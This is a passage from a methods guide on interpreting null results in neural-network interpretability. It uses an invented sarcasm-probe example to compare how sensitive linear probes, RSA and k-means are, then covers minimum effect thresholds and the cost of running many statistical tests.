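All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to know whether a layer distinguishes sincere from sarcastic texts, and has 500 texts for training a probe and 500 for testing it. The researcher decides in advance that a difference of 1 standard deviation would matter, since the best linear readout would then be right 69% of the time. The planted signal lies along the 40th principal component, where the activations vary little, and only at the last of 25 tokens. The table gives the smallest difference that each statistic detects in 80% of trials:

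| Statistic | Last token | Average over 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| RSA, centred cosine distances | 1.2 | not detected |
| RSA, cosine distances without centring | 2.0 | not detected |
| K-means, k = 10 | 8 | not detected |
| K-means, k = 2 | not detected | not detected |

"Not detected" means that even the largest planted difference, 10 standard deviations, was not enough.

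With the real labels and the last token, k-means has an ARI of 0.001 and the probe has an accuracy of 50.8% (95% interval: 46.4% to 55.2%). Both are null results, but the k-means result is almost useless here because k-means could have missed a difference eight times as large as the one that matters.

The probe is more informative. With a planted difference of 1, its accuracy averages 66%, far above the interval. With a planted difference of 0.4, its accuracy exceeds the real score of 50.8% in 95% of trials. The researcher can therefore report that any difference of this kind is probably below 0.4 standard deviations, which is too small to matter by the standard set in advance. If the researcher had only averaged over tokens, the same real score would be inconclusive, because the probe would need a difference of 2.5 to exceed it as often.

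RSA falls in between. A null result from centred distances would rule out very large differences, but could easily occur with a difference of 1. The researcher should also plant signals along other components, since RSA and k-means detect signals much better in high-variance directions.

When computing confidence intervals for a statistic based on pairs of texts, it is better to subsample the texts without replacement than to sample with replacement. A text drawn twice has a distance of zero from its copy, which distorts the distance matrix.

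### What makes an effect large enough to matter

No general rule determines the smallest effect that matters, so a report should state the threshold and when the researcher chose it. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much prompt wording affects language models that grade answers, treats changes below 0.02 in its score as unimportant, and states that this threshold was set after the first results. For one task, 9 of 24 estimates were below the threshold, but 13 of the 24 comparisons could not have detected an effect as large as the one they reported. The paper therefore does not call the result a null.

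The same smallest detectable effect can make a null result informative in one setting but not in another. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) ran simulated effects through its own estimator to find the smallest effects its experiments on AI agents in markets could detect. In the hardest group of problems, the smallest detectable effect of strategic prompting was 0.36, about half the typical error of 0.69, so the null result was informative. In a slightly easier group it was 0.38, more than the typical error of 0.28, so the experiment might not have detected even a prompt that removed all the error.

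The method for extracting the vectors also affects the result, as it did in the GoEmotions study. *From Associations to Activations* compared language models' activations with their word associations and found average correlations from 0.08 to 0.55, depending on the model and extraction method. A null result from one combination is therefore hard to generalise, and a report should include every combination the researcher tried.

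### The cost of trying many statistics

Trying several statistics makes a null result more informative, but it also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and no real structure, the probability of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Four statistics with five ways of pooling make 20 tests, although the probability is somewhat lower if the tests are related.

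*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which brain scans seemed to show social emotions in a dead fish because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests. The paper repeats the exercise by correlating principal components from every layer of an untrained BERT with the sentiment of 300 sentences. Some of the correlations have p-values below 0.05.

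The remedy, as in the calibration of CKA, is to repeat the entire search on each shuffle, including the choice of the best result. This also accounts for related tests if the researcher first converts the scores to a common scale, such as p-values.

Correcting for multiple tests makes real effects harder to detect. With 20 independent tests, each needs a p-value of about 0.0025. To keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect with one particular test, the effect has to be 47% larger, or the sample 2.15 times as big. Choosing one main statistic in advance and treating the others as exploratory usually requires less data. Cacioli did this by registering the comparison between the continuum and the jump before collecting any data.

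A researcher can search for a null result as easily as for a positive one. For example, someone who hopes to show that a model has no representation of sarcasm could run k-means with two clusters on averaged activations and report an adjusted Rand index (ARI) near zero, even though a linear probe on the last token might have found that representation.
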